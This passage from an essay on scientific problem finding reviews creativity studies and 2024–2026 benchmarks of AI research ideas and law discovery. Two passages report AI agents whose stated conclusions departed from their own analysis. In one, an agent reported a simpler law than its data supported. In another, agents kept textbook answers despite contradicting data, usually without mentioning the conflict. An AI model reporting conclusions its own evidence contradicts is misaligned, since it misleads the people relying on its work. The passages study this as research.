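The best-known study of problem finding is about artists. In *The Creative Vision* (1976), Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi describe an experiment with 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Each student entered a studio with two tables, one holding 27 objects and the other empty. He chose some objects, arranged them on the empty table and drew them. The instructions left him to decide what the drawing should be about.

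Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi measured problem finding by watching the students work. They recorded how many objects each one handled, how closely he examined them and how unusual his choices were. They also recorded how long he took to settle on a composition, and whether he rearranged the objects or changed direction after starting to draw. Established artists then rated the drawings. Students who had explored more tended to make drawings that the artists found more original. Exploration was less strongly linked to technical skill.

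About seven years later, many of the students had given up art. Those with high problem-finding scores were more likely to have succeeded as artists. A later follow-up, about eighteen years after the experiment, still found a modest relationship. That is impressive for a measure based on one afternoon's drawing, but the sample was small, and the correlation does not show that exploring made the work original. Students who cared more about art may have explored more and also stayed in art longer.

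It is also unclear how much of this applies to science. A still life has no wrong answer, but a chemist may ask an unusual question and find out by experiment that it was a bad one. Critics and galleries largely decide which artists succeed, so the follow-up may partly measure how well a student suited the art world. Keeping the problem open while working on it is probably valuable in science too, since Lavoisier did the same. In the BigTrak study, the Experimenters also gained from exploring without a hypothesis, though the Theorists found the rule too.

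No one seems to have run an equally long study of scientists. The recent tests of AI systems assess the questions a system produces, not how it arrives at them.

### From rating ideas to carrying them out

The first large comparison of human and AI research ideas relied on expert opinion. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language technology researchers. Some wrote ideas, and reviewers rated these alongside a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. On average, the reviewers found the AI ideas more novel but slightly less feasible.

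*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested whether the ratings held up once the ideas were tried. Forty-three researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some human and some AI-generated, and wrote them up as short papers. When reviewers scored the papers, the AI ideas dropped much further from their original ratings than the human ideas did, and their advantage largely disappeared. The models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. But the method exposed a weakness that other tests still have. Rating an untried idea means predicting how it will turn out, and experts often get this wrong.

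### Scoring questions against later research

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, avoids asking experts how good a question seems, and looks at what later researchers did with it. This is a *historical-cutoff test*: the system sees only what people knew before a certain date, and its score depends on what they found afterwards. Mao's subject is the atmospheres of planets around other stars, with a cutoff at the end of 2020. The larger of two runs worked like this:

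1. Mao collected 4,040 papers from before the cutoff and 5,754 from after it.
2. Several generators wrote questions using the earlier papers.
3. Mao froze the questions so that nobody could edit them later.
4. For each question, a program retrieved the eight later abstracts most similar to it.
5. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, read these abstracts and judged whether later work had answered the question, partly addressed it, posed it without answering it or ignored it. It separately judged whether the evidence had supported or refuted the question's premise.

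A question from the smaller run shows why the premise is labelled separately. A 2017 analysis had found very little water in the atmosphere of the planet HD 209458 b, and the question was whether the planet really has so little or the result was an artefact of the analysis's assumptions. By 2025, three independent studies had indicated that it was an artefact. Mao counts this as an answered question with a refuted premise and considers such cases especially valuable.

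The system that generated the question originally took the low water level for granted. Before Mao froze the question, a person who knew the later literature reworded it as a choice between two explanations. The system therefore found the question, but a human did an important part of the framing.

In the larger run, Mao compared plain prompting with generators that start from conflicts in the literature. A simple program searched for pairs of abstracts in which one reported finding a chemical on a planet and the other reported not finding it. Either a fixed template or GPT-4.1 then turned each conflict into a question. The table gives the results for 125 questions of each type.

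| Source of the questions | Addressed at all | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template applied to random papers | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Template applied to highly cited papers | 87% | 26% | 3.2% |
| Conflicting papers, worded by a template | 77% | 25% | 2.4% |
| Conflicting papers, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 asked broad questions that nearly every later paper touched on but few settled. About 5 per cent of its questions named a specific object, such as a planet, compared with 95 per cent when it worked from conflicting papers. It was much better at putting a disagreement into words than at finding one on its own.

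GPT-4.1 was trained on papers published after 2020, but contamination does not seem to explain the gap. Mao repeated the comparison with a 2024 cutoff, so the papers used for scoring appeared after the model's training ended. Later work answered 32 per cent of the 50 questions generated from conflicting papers and 16 per cent of the 50 generated by plain prompting.

The result is partly unsurprising, because if two papers contradict each other, at least one probably contains a mistake, and a question about the contradiction has a good chance of exposing a false premise. The generator produces only questions of this type. All their terms, such as the planet and the chemical, already belong to the field, so this is problem finding within normal science. Mao also tested only one way of prompting a single model family, and does not claim that language models cannot originate questions.

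The method would also have undervalued Einstein. He took eight years to answer the question he asked in 1907, so a test with a five-year window would have counted it as unanswered.

The labels are another weakness. Mao had two human raters label 90 questions and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the proportion expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two raters agreed on 41 to 44 per cent of labels, but chance would have produced about 30 per cent, so κ was only 0.17. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with each other much more, with a κ of 0.60, but neither had a κ above 0.21 with either human.

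The 0.17 measures agreement between a non-expert who had helped to build one of the systems under test and a hired team of professional annotators, so it doesn't show how well two astronomers would agree. Both raters were also judging whether later papers had answered a question, not whether the question was good. Mao concludes that the percentages depend too much on the rater to be used on their own, but that comparisons by the same judge are safer. With two other models as judges, conflicting papers still produced more answered questions than plain prompting did.

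Mao has since frozen 200 new questions, 50 from each of four generators, to score against papers published from 2027 to 2030, which no present model can have read. The agreement problem will remain unless someone improves the labels before the scoring.

### What AI proposals have in common

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI proposals with the research an entire field went on to do. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, using literature up to the end of 2025. A language model then compared papers published in 2026 with the most similar proposals, checking whether they shared a type of contribution, a problem, a motivation, an approach and a research plan. The score gave more weight to the features that papers rarely share.

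On this measure, the AI proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18 per cent as well as those papers matched one another. The human papers scored only about 11 to 14 per cent against one another, so a low score for any one proposal means very little. The AI proposals matched the papers more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans.

Because a proposal that nobody pursued could still be good, Zhong and colleagues had experts review some of the proposals blind. Those that resembled no human paper did worst, which makes it less likely that the models were mostly finding good questions that people had overlooked. The models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models may do better.

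AI models also tend to propose the same kind of idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to each of 11,683 published papers. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of the earlier works and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas were motivated by connecting separate lines of research, compared with 12 per cent of those in the published papers.

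The prompt probably exaggerated this difference. It asked models to look for gaps across the papers they were given, which invites ideas that combine those papers. The human researchers had no such instruction and knew far more than a handful of abstracts. But *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 12 leading models from four providers also converged on similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. Campbell and Simonton's theory of discovery implies that running more copies of such models would help less than one might expect from their number.

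### Asking judges which question is better

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, test the choice of research question separately from study design. Their test, SnyderBench, is named after James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who supervised Hall's doctorate. Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after reading summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers.

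The graders were PhD candidates and language models. They compared each AI proposal with a condensed Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which proposal would reveal more about something important, assuming nobody yet knew the answers.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9 per cent of the time, but almost every leading model released since January 2026 has won more often than it lost. Older models proposed crude comparisons, such as between states that had adopted a policy and states that had not. Newer models propose using natural experiments, in which an accident separates a policy's effect from those of other causes.

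The models' questions have improved much less. The Chinese news site DoNews published the detailed scores in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra won 93 per cent of comparisons on design, but no OpenAI model won more than half of those on the value of its question. Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder on questions.

Snyder's highly cited papers are a demanding standard, and perhaps a biased one. They address questions that political scientists already consider important, and the human graders learned what is important from the same field. Hall and Myers chose graders who did not know Snyder's work well, which hides the authorship but does not remove the influence of Snyder's work on the discipline.

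The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person asked it, but that fits poorly with a blind comparison, in which the graders did not know who had asked each question. The disagreement cannot have been complete, because some models lost consistently, and all of them would have scored close to 50 per cent if every grader had chosen at random. The AI graders may account for most of the shared preference behind those losses.

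SnyderBench and IdeaTaste seem to disagree about where AI is weak. The models in SnyderBench designed studies well but asked dull questions, while those in IdeaTaste identified the directions the field took but not the concrete approaches. Part of the explanation may be that IdeaTaste rewards proposals for resembling what people did, so an equally good but different approach earns no credit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the expert reviewers also rated the AI proposals below human papers, with the widest gap on chances of success. The two tests also covered different fields and models, and nobody has run both on the same proposals.

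*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines whether models can recognise a good proposal, which is closer to Laudan's context of pursuit than to problem finding. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten AI safety researchers scored them, with four assigned to each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53 per cent of the time. Afterwards, agreement was 68 per cent among judgements that researchers held with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time.

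Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Even Fable 5's lead over chance is narrow, given only 92 pairs. Some of its errors came from rewarding proposals for answering the prompt that inspired them, although the rubric said not to focus on this. Its accuracy was 69 per cent when the two proposals came from different prompts.

Keeping only the clearest pairs makes the test more reliable but less relevant to paradigm-inventing research. Proposals to change a field's basic ideas often divide experts, which makes them more likely to be excluded.

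### Training models on a field's past choices

Developers can also train a model on a field's past decisions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) did this for eight disciplines in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They reduced published articles to short pitches with the research question and theoretical framing, but no methods, results or names. The model had to predict which of four tiers the journal belonged to, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

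In management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members took the same test. Excluding ties, the majority vote among those who rated a pitch was right 41.6 per cent of the time. Leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1 per cent, and a small model trained on past articles and their journal tiers reached 59.2 per cent. In other fields, the most accurate trained models scored from 55 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology.

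These models did learn something about what journals publish, but it is debatable whether that counts as "taste". Which journal publishes an article depends on its methods, results and authors as well as its question, and a model may learn which topics are fashionable. A model can also learn only the standards that the field has already applied, and a question that makes sense only in a new framework may look weak by those standards.

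Citations are the usual alternative. Tong and colleagues, in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), trained a model using the citation counts of accepted papers. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Baig and colleagues note that other tests use how quickly a paper gathers citations. These tests give a faster answer but favour ideas that others can use at once, so Copernicus's work would not have done well on them.

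### Is the quality of a question measurable?

Judges also agree poorly outside AI research. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies of peer review in which agreement between reviewers averaged κ = 0.17, the same figure Mao obtained for a different task. In Gong and colleagues' own panels, agreement on the pitches was even lower, between 0.03 and 0.05.

Such numbers are compatible with a real difference in quality. Suppose one of two questions is better, and each judge independently picks it 60 per cent of the time. Two judges will then agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Yet a majority of 25 such judges will pick the better question about 85 per cent of the time. The success of Gong and colleagues' trained models also suggests that a field's decisions contain a pattern that its individual members reproduce poorly.

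Baig and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they recorded the researchers' discussions and classified the causes of disagreement. In 37 per cent of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal or did not know of earlier work, or the text was confusing or its relation to the prompt was unclear. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts that an experiment could in principle settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. Only 21 per cent came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. The remaining 19 per cent had other causes.

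Most of the explained disagreement was therefore about things people can check or clarify. This suggests that the quality of ordinary research questions can be measured, but that researchers have so far measured it badly. Better instructions, time for discussion and more judges would help. Some disagreement about values would remain, so a test should report whose values it uses.

Adding more judges may not help when evaluating a question that might change a paradigm. Averaging their judgments reduces the effect of their independent mistakes but not of the assumptions they share, and a paradigm consists largely of shared assumptions. For example, twenty-five chemists who believed in phlogiston could all have agreed that the weight metals gain when roasted was a minor puzzle.

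## Noticing an anomaly and deciding what it threatens

The chemists who thought the weight of roasted metals was a minor puzzle had not overlooked it. They knew the fact and underestimated what it threatened. Responding well to an anomaly takes four steps:

1. Detecting a deviation, which means seeing that a result differs from what the theory predicts.
2. Ruling out error in the instrument, the sample or the calculation.
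3. Deciding which assumption to blame.
4. Revising that assumption.

A scientist can go wrong in detecting an anomaly, in checking whether it is an error, or in deciding which assumption it threatens. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The deviation was in the data, but the physicists later traced it to a badly connected optical cable, so relativity needed no revision. The chemists who gave phlogiston negative weight had detected an anomaly and checked it for error, but they blamed the wrong assumption.

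Assigning blame is hard for a logical reason, which the physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906. A theory T predicts an observation only with the help of other assumptions, such as A₁, that the telescope is accurate, and A₂, that astronomers know all the planets. If the prediction fails, all that follows is:

not (T and A₁ and A₂ and …)

At least one of the assumptions in the brackets is false, but the failed prediction doesn't identify it.

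### Seeing what one expects to see

Kuhn used an experiment with playing cards to explain why anomalies are hard to see. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 Harvard and Radcliffe students five cards each, one at a time. Between one and four of the cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Students saw each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second, until they had named it correctly twice in a row.

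The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They recognised all the normal cards by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about a tenth of the trick cards at a full second. Before recognising a trick card, nearly all of them (27 of 28) at some point reported an ordinary card, such as calling the red six of spades a six of hearts. Half saw the red trick cards in an in-between colour, such as purple or brown. A few became confused, and one was no longer sure it was a playing card.

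Kuhn took this as a model of discovery, in which novelty emerges against the resistance of expectation, but the word "resistance" is doubtful. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one later study of the experiment, by Horner and Tung (2011), with a mixed outcome. It quotes their conclusion that the findings are "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". The students may have been guessing sensibly, since nearly every spade they had ever seen was black and they had only a few hundredths of a second to look. The cards are also an unusually easy anomaly to notice, because anyone given time can see that a spade is red, whereas a deviation in a planet's orbit appears only after months of calculation.

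People sometimes fail to produce the result that would contradict their hypothesis. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They proposed further sets of three numbers, learned whether each set fitted, and announced the rule once they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right the first time, 13 announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule.

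A typical student suspected that the numbers had to go up by two and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. Every set that fitted the student's rule also fitted Wason's, so only a set that broke the student's rule, such as 1, 2, 10, could have exposed the mistake. The students who were right the first time tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for those who were wrong. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, just over half of the next sets they tried still fitted it, though some of these may have been tests of something else, such as the order of the numbers.

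Many psychologists saw this as evidence of a confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of this apparent bias is a "positive test strategy", the habit of testing cases where one expects the hypothesis to hold. The strategy fails in Wason's task because he chose a rule broader than almost anything a student would guess. It works well when the guess is too broad. A chemist who believes that every metal gains weight when roasted will find any exception by roasting more metals. The students' habit was therefore reasonable, but scientists can't tell in advance whether a hypothesis is too narrow or too broad, and researchers who run only experiments in which they expect the theory to hold may never see an anomaly.

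### What people do with a result that doesn't fit

In a 1993 review, the educational psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer listed seven ways people respond to data that contradict a theory. In 1998 they tested the list on 168 undergraduates, who read about a scientific theory and then about data that contradicted it, and wrote down what they thought of the conflict. The results led them to add an eighth response, uncertainty about whether the data are valid. The examples below apply their list to a believer in phlogiston who hears that roasted metals gain weight.

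| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Carry on without mentioning it |
| Reject the data | Say that the balance was faulty |
| Be unsure of the data | Say that the measurement might be wrong |
| Exclude the data from the theory's scope | Say that weight is a matter for physicists |
| Put the data aside for later | Trust that somebody will explain it one day |
| Reinterpret the data | Say that particles of fire entered the metal |
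| Adjust a minor part of the theory | Give phlogiston negative weight |
| Change the theory | Conclude that the metal absorbed part of the air |

Only the last response gives up the central idea, but some of the others can be reasonable. The OPERA physicists, for example, were right to doubt their data. The catalogue describes how people respond but gives no criteria for when they should respond that way.

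Dunbar's recordings of molecular biology lab meetings show how scientists decide whether to blame their method or their theory for an unexpected result. In an analysis he published with Jonathan Fugelsang and others in 2004, just over half of 417 results were unexpected. The scientists first blamed the method for nearly nine in ten of these, and often compared the experiment with similar ones to find the fault. They often then ran further experiments, and became more willing to change their theory when the unexpected result recurred.

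Blaming the method first is usually sensible in a laboratory where experiments often go wrong, because repeating an experiment takes less work than rebuilding a theory. The policy works badly when a result is hard to repeat. Most of these surprises threatened only a local hypothesis, such as what one gene does, whereas anomalies in Kuhn's sense contradict what the whole field accepts. Dunbar's scientists dealt with the unexpected almost daily, so coping with surprises cannot by itself be what separates someone like Lavoisier from other chemists.

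### Uranus and Mercury

Two problems in nineteenth-century astronomy show how hard it is to tell which assumption is wrong when observations contradict a prediction. By the early 1840s Uranus was more than an arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) from where Newton's theory predicted it would be. Some astronomers wondered whether gravity followed a different law so far from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead kept Newton's law and dropped the assumption that all the planets were known. Each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's position.

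Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun slowly moves around the sun, by about 575 arcseconds per century in modern figures. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532, which leaves 43 unexplained. In 1859 Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 and again proposed unseen matter, perhaps a planet inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing such a planet cross the sun, and it became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, including during eclipses, but never reliably found it.

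In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried blaming the law instead. He showed that Mercury would move correctly if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This was a revision of Newton's theory, and it was also wrong, because it didn't fit the motion of the moon. Einstein's theory of 1915 gave the extra movement per orbit as:

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the orbit's longest diameter, and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. No number in the formula was chosen to fit Mercury. For Mercury, the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and the planet completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century.

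Le Verrier used the same reasoning for Uranus and Mercury, and was right only about Uranus. Nothing known in 1859 showed that Newton's theory would fail for Mercury, and after the discovery of Neptune, an unseen planet was the more likely explanation. Both times, his proposal had the advantage that astronomers could check it by looking. A fair test of this capacity should give credit for attributing an anomaly to something that can be checked, and for dropping that explanation when the checks fail. The test should also include both cases where the accepted theory holds and cases where it fails. Otherwise a system could do well without any judgement, since always defending the theory would give the right answer for Uranus, and always attacking it would at least lead the system to suspect the right assumption for Mercury.

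### Altered-law worlds

A language model knows how both stories end, so asking it about Mercury tests its memory. An *altered-law world* avoids this. It is a simulated system whose laws differ from the real ones, so that remembered science gives the wrong answer. The difficulty this creates is easiest to see in terms of probabilities. If D is the data, then:

log [P(new | D) / P(old | D)] = log [P(D | new) / P(D | old)] + log [P(new) / P(old)]

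The left side compares how probable the new and old laws are after seeing the data. The first term on the right measures how much better the new law predicts the data, and the last compares how plausible the two laws seemed beforehand. Someone who starts out thinking the old law a million times more probable should switch only if the new law makes the data more than a million times as likely as the old law does. That confidence in the old law is justified for real gravity, but it makes the correct law harder to accept in an altered world, and the test is whether the system accepts it anyway.

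*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a September pilot of one such test, Synthetic Universes. The test pairs familiar physical systems with altered versions and gives tabulated observations with neutral variable names to an agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The agent can analyse the data with Python and must state the law. A program then runs that law forward to test whether it predicts how the motion continues and what happens from a different starting point. A separate check compares the law with the one that generated the data. The table shows the results for the 20 altered trials.

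| System | Usual law | Altered law | Predicted well | Recovered the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Force ∝ x | Force ∝ x^1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | Force ∝ 1/r² | Force ∝ 1/r^2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | Force ∝ v | Force ∝ v^1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Acceleration ∝ sin θ | Extra term that grows with θ | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Two others | Various | Various | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
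| Total | | | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Only two of the 20 trials succeeded on both measures. In one of the drag runs, the agent failed after detecting the anomaly. Its analysis favoured an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but it reported the familiar law with an exponent of 1 because that was simpler. The wrong law still passed the prediction test, so a test that scored only predictions would have counted this as a discovery. The law probably passed because drag slows everything down and the two laws soon give similar motion.

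In one of the gravity runs, the agent rejected the inverse-square law because the orbit's closest point kept moving, which is the same kind of evidence that Mercury provided. But the signal was far stronger, since an exponent of 2.3 moves that point of a nearly circular orbit by about 70 degrees on every revolution, compared with a tenth of an arcsecond for Mercury. The agent also didn't have to consider an unseen planet like Vulcan, because its task was to find a law, not to decide whether the law or something else was at fault.

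These numbers are provisional because Chauhan attempted only 23 of the 60 planned trials, and only two of the completed ones used unaltered laws. Without more of those controls, nobody can tell whether the agent failed because the laws were unfamiliar or because the problems were hard, so Chauhan makes no claim about how much prior knowledge interferes. The pilot also had a design flaw. In one of the two systems grouped together above, agents repeatedly found a simple conserved quantity that Chauhan had not meant to include.

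*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the same month, used less famous laws. The researchers took 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. For each, they added something new to a published formula, such as an extra term for how earthquake shaking fades with distance, and built a simulator that obeyed the altered formula. Fourteen models chose which measurements to take and then stated the law. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42 per cent of the problems, while GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did so in none.

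Huang and colleagues also checked which published formulas each model could write down from memory. Averaged over the models, runs recovered the published part of the law 92 per cent of the time when every model could write down the formula, and 61 per cent of the time when none could. They recovered the complete law only 12 to 13 per cent of the time in both groups. So of the runs that found the published part, roughly one in seven also found the new part when the formula was well known, and one in five when it was obscure. This fits the idea that recognising a formula sometimes stops a model from looking further, though the two groups of problems may also have differed in difficulty. In the best-known case, the Beer–Lambert law for how a substance absorbs light, all fourteen models found the textbook formula but none found the new part.

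The experimenters chose the variables in both studies. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) left more open in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* They work at ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, and they built five invented worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules unlike anything on Earth, which ARIA keeps secret so that models cannot train on them. An agent called Albert gets three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to investigate. One part of Albert proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, a third runs the experiment, and the cycle repeats.

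GPT-5.5 found all five of the chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five, and there were some rules that no model found. This is good evidence that models available by June 2026 could discover some rules they had never read about. It is weaker evidence of how reliably they do so, because Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs in each world and did not penalize false rules. ARIA leaves open whether models can produce hypotheses that go "against the canon". Its invented worlds can't settle that, because they have no canon. The agent brings habits of thought from Earth, but it has no theory of the invented world that has worked until now.

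### When the data contradict the textbook

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, October 2026) put accepted knowledge and data in direct conflict. It used 18 multiple-choice questions about measurements of individual cells. Ten were about genes, such as which gene marks a certain type of cell, and others were about things like the proportions of different cell types. Zhang and Li made several versions of the data behind each question. One kept the evidence for the right answer, another removed it, and a third reversed it so that it supported a different option. The agents received the same question each time.

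The agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 per cent with no data. When Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the agents reported in 35 per cent of runs that the data could not decide the question, but in 84 per cent of those runs they still gave the original answer. In one case, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene PECAM1, a standard marker of the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing from the data, then chose it as the only option left. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, the agents followed the data in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent. The score fell from 95 to 41 per cent when Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also responded to both changes. Under a stricter version, which requires the agent to say when the evidence is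 missing, every agent in the study scored between 17 and 28 per cent.

Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting", but keeping the original answer can be reasonable. A biologist whose data contradicted a well-established marker gene would probably suspect mislabelled samples, just as Le Verrier suspected an unseen planet before he doubted Newton's laws. Two details weaken this defence. In most of the runs where the agent kept its answer, it never mentioned a conflict, and a scientist who doubts the data should say so. And when the reversal looked biologically ordinary, the agents followed the data only slightly more often, in 67 per cent of runs.

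Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions about genes. The share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 58 to 93 per cent, and accuracy with the original data hardly changed. The agents could therefore do the analysis, but familiar names made them less likely to act on it. The study is small, but the effect is large and also appeared in OpenAI's models. Automatic grading would not have caught the problem. When Zhang and Li had other language models grade the runs against the original answer key, the graders nearly always scored an agent that followed the reversed data lower than one that ignored it.

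*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) tests how models propose explanations before anyone has settled on one. It uses 988 documents, including research papers, accident investigations and reports on computer failures. GPT-5.4 rewrote each document to remove the conclusions and leave the facts. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses and ways to check them, and another model compared their answers in pairs. The comparison also included unlabelled hypotheses drawn from the original documents, which ranked fourth, behind those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

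This does not mean that the three models reasoned better than the investigators. GPT-5.4 had also extracted the investigators' hypotheses from the documents, so they were not in the investigators' own words, and the judge scored hypotheses on insight, evidence and variety but not on whether they were true. The test is still a useful measure of whether a model can list several plausible causes and explain how to tell them apart. It barely tests detection, because somebody had already investigated each case and written down the facts that mattered. The model received those facts in a few pages, whereas an investigator may have to find them in a warehouse of wreckage.

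### Hits and false alarms

ARIA does not deduct marks for false rules, which matters because a system can find nearly every anomaly by flagging almost everything. Suppose a test contains 40 data sets with a planted anomaly and 40 clean ones. System A flags 32 of the sets with anomalies and 4 of the clean ones, while System B flags 38 and 26. B scores higher if only hits count, with 95 per cent against 80, but it also wrongly flags 65 per cent of the clean sets, compared with 10 per cent for A.

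Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say "yes" using a measure called *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). It assumes that each data set gives the observer some impression of oddness, that these impressions follow a bell curve, and that the curve for anomalous sets has the same width as the curve for clean ones but sits further along the scale. The observer flags anything above a certain threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

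d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of anomalies flagged and F is the proportion of clean sets flagged. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An observer that guesses has a d′ of 0, no matter how often it says "yes".

- System A: z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12
- System B: z(0.95) − z(0.65) = 1.64 − 0.39 = 1.26

A therefore discriminates much better, and B scores more hits only because its threshold is lower. With just 40 data sets of each type, chance could still explain a gap this large, so a real comparison would need more data sets.

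The difference grows when anomalies are rare, as they are in research. If 20 of 2,000 data sets contained a real anomaly, A would flag 16 of the 20 along with 198 clean sets, so about one in 13 of its alarms would be real. B would flag 19 along with 1,287 clean sets, so about one in 69 would be real. A laboratory could follow up A's alarms, though it would spend most of its time on errors, as Dunbar's biologists did, but it would soon start ignoring B's.

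Zhang and Li did include a check of this kind. They made harmless changes to the data, such as shuffling the order of the cells, and the agents' answers stayed the same 98 per cent of the time. Synthetic Universes would have a similar check if its unaltered trials were complete, because an agent that reported a strange exponent for ordinary gravity would be raising a false alarm.

### Does a warning spoil the test?

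Asking a system "is anything odd here?" prompts it to look for an anomaly. Bruner and Postman's results suggest how much this can matter. When a trick card was the first thing a student saw, the average recognition threshold was 360 milliseconds. After one trick card it fell to 230, and after two or three it fell to 84. Practice with normal cards didn't help, so the students improved mainly because they knew that a card could be wrong.

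A warning can make an observer readier to say "yes", which d′ corrects for, but it can also make the observer search harder, which raises d′. It also tells the observer in advance that a deviation is worth reporting, a judgement that scientists normally have to make for themselves. Priestley and Lavoisier both mixed the new gas with nitric oxide, saw the result that ordinary air would give and moved on. If someone had told them that the gas was not air, they would probably have varied the quantities at once.

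A test that warns the system to look for errors is still useful, because scientists also check for errors deliberately, and a system that fails after a warning is unlikely to do better without one. But such a test measures deliberate checking more than spontaneous noticing. Of the tests described here, Zhang and Li's comes closest to measuring noticing, because its questions looked routine. It still required every agent to state whether the data supported its answer, which was a hint that the data might not.

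Testers can measure the effect of the warning directly in language models, because a model can start afresh every time, whereas Bruner and Postman could surprise each student only once. A tester could give the same data sets to two copies of a model, one with an ordinary task and one with a warning, and compare how well each separates the anomalous sets from the clean ones. If the unwarned copy does much worse, the model can recognise an anomaly but still depends on someone else to suspect that there is one.

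## Analogy between distant fields

Scientists who reject an accepted assumption need a replacement, and they sometimes borrow one from another field. Kepler used light as an analogy for the power that moves the planets, and James Clerk Maxwell compared electric and magnetic fields to fluids and machinery. Such analogies can suggest how the parts of an unfamiliar system work together before anyone can observe them.

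### Kepler's comparison with light

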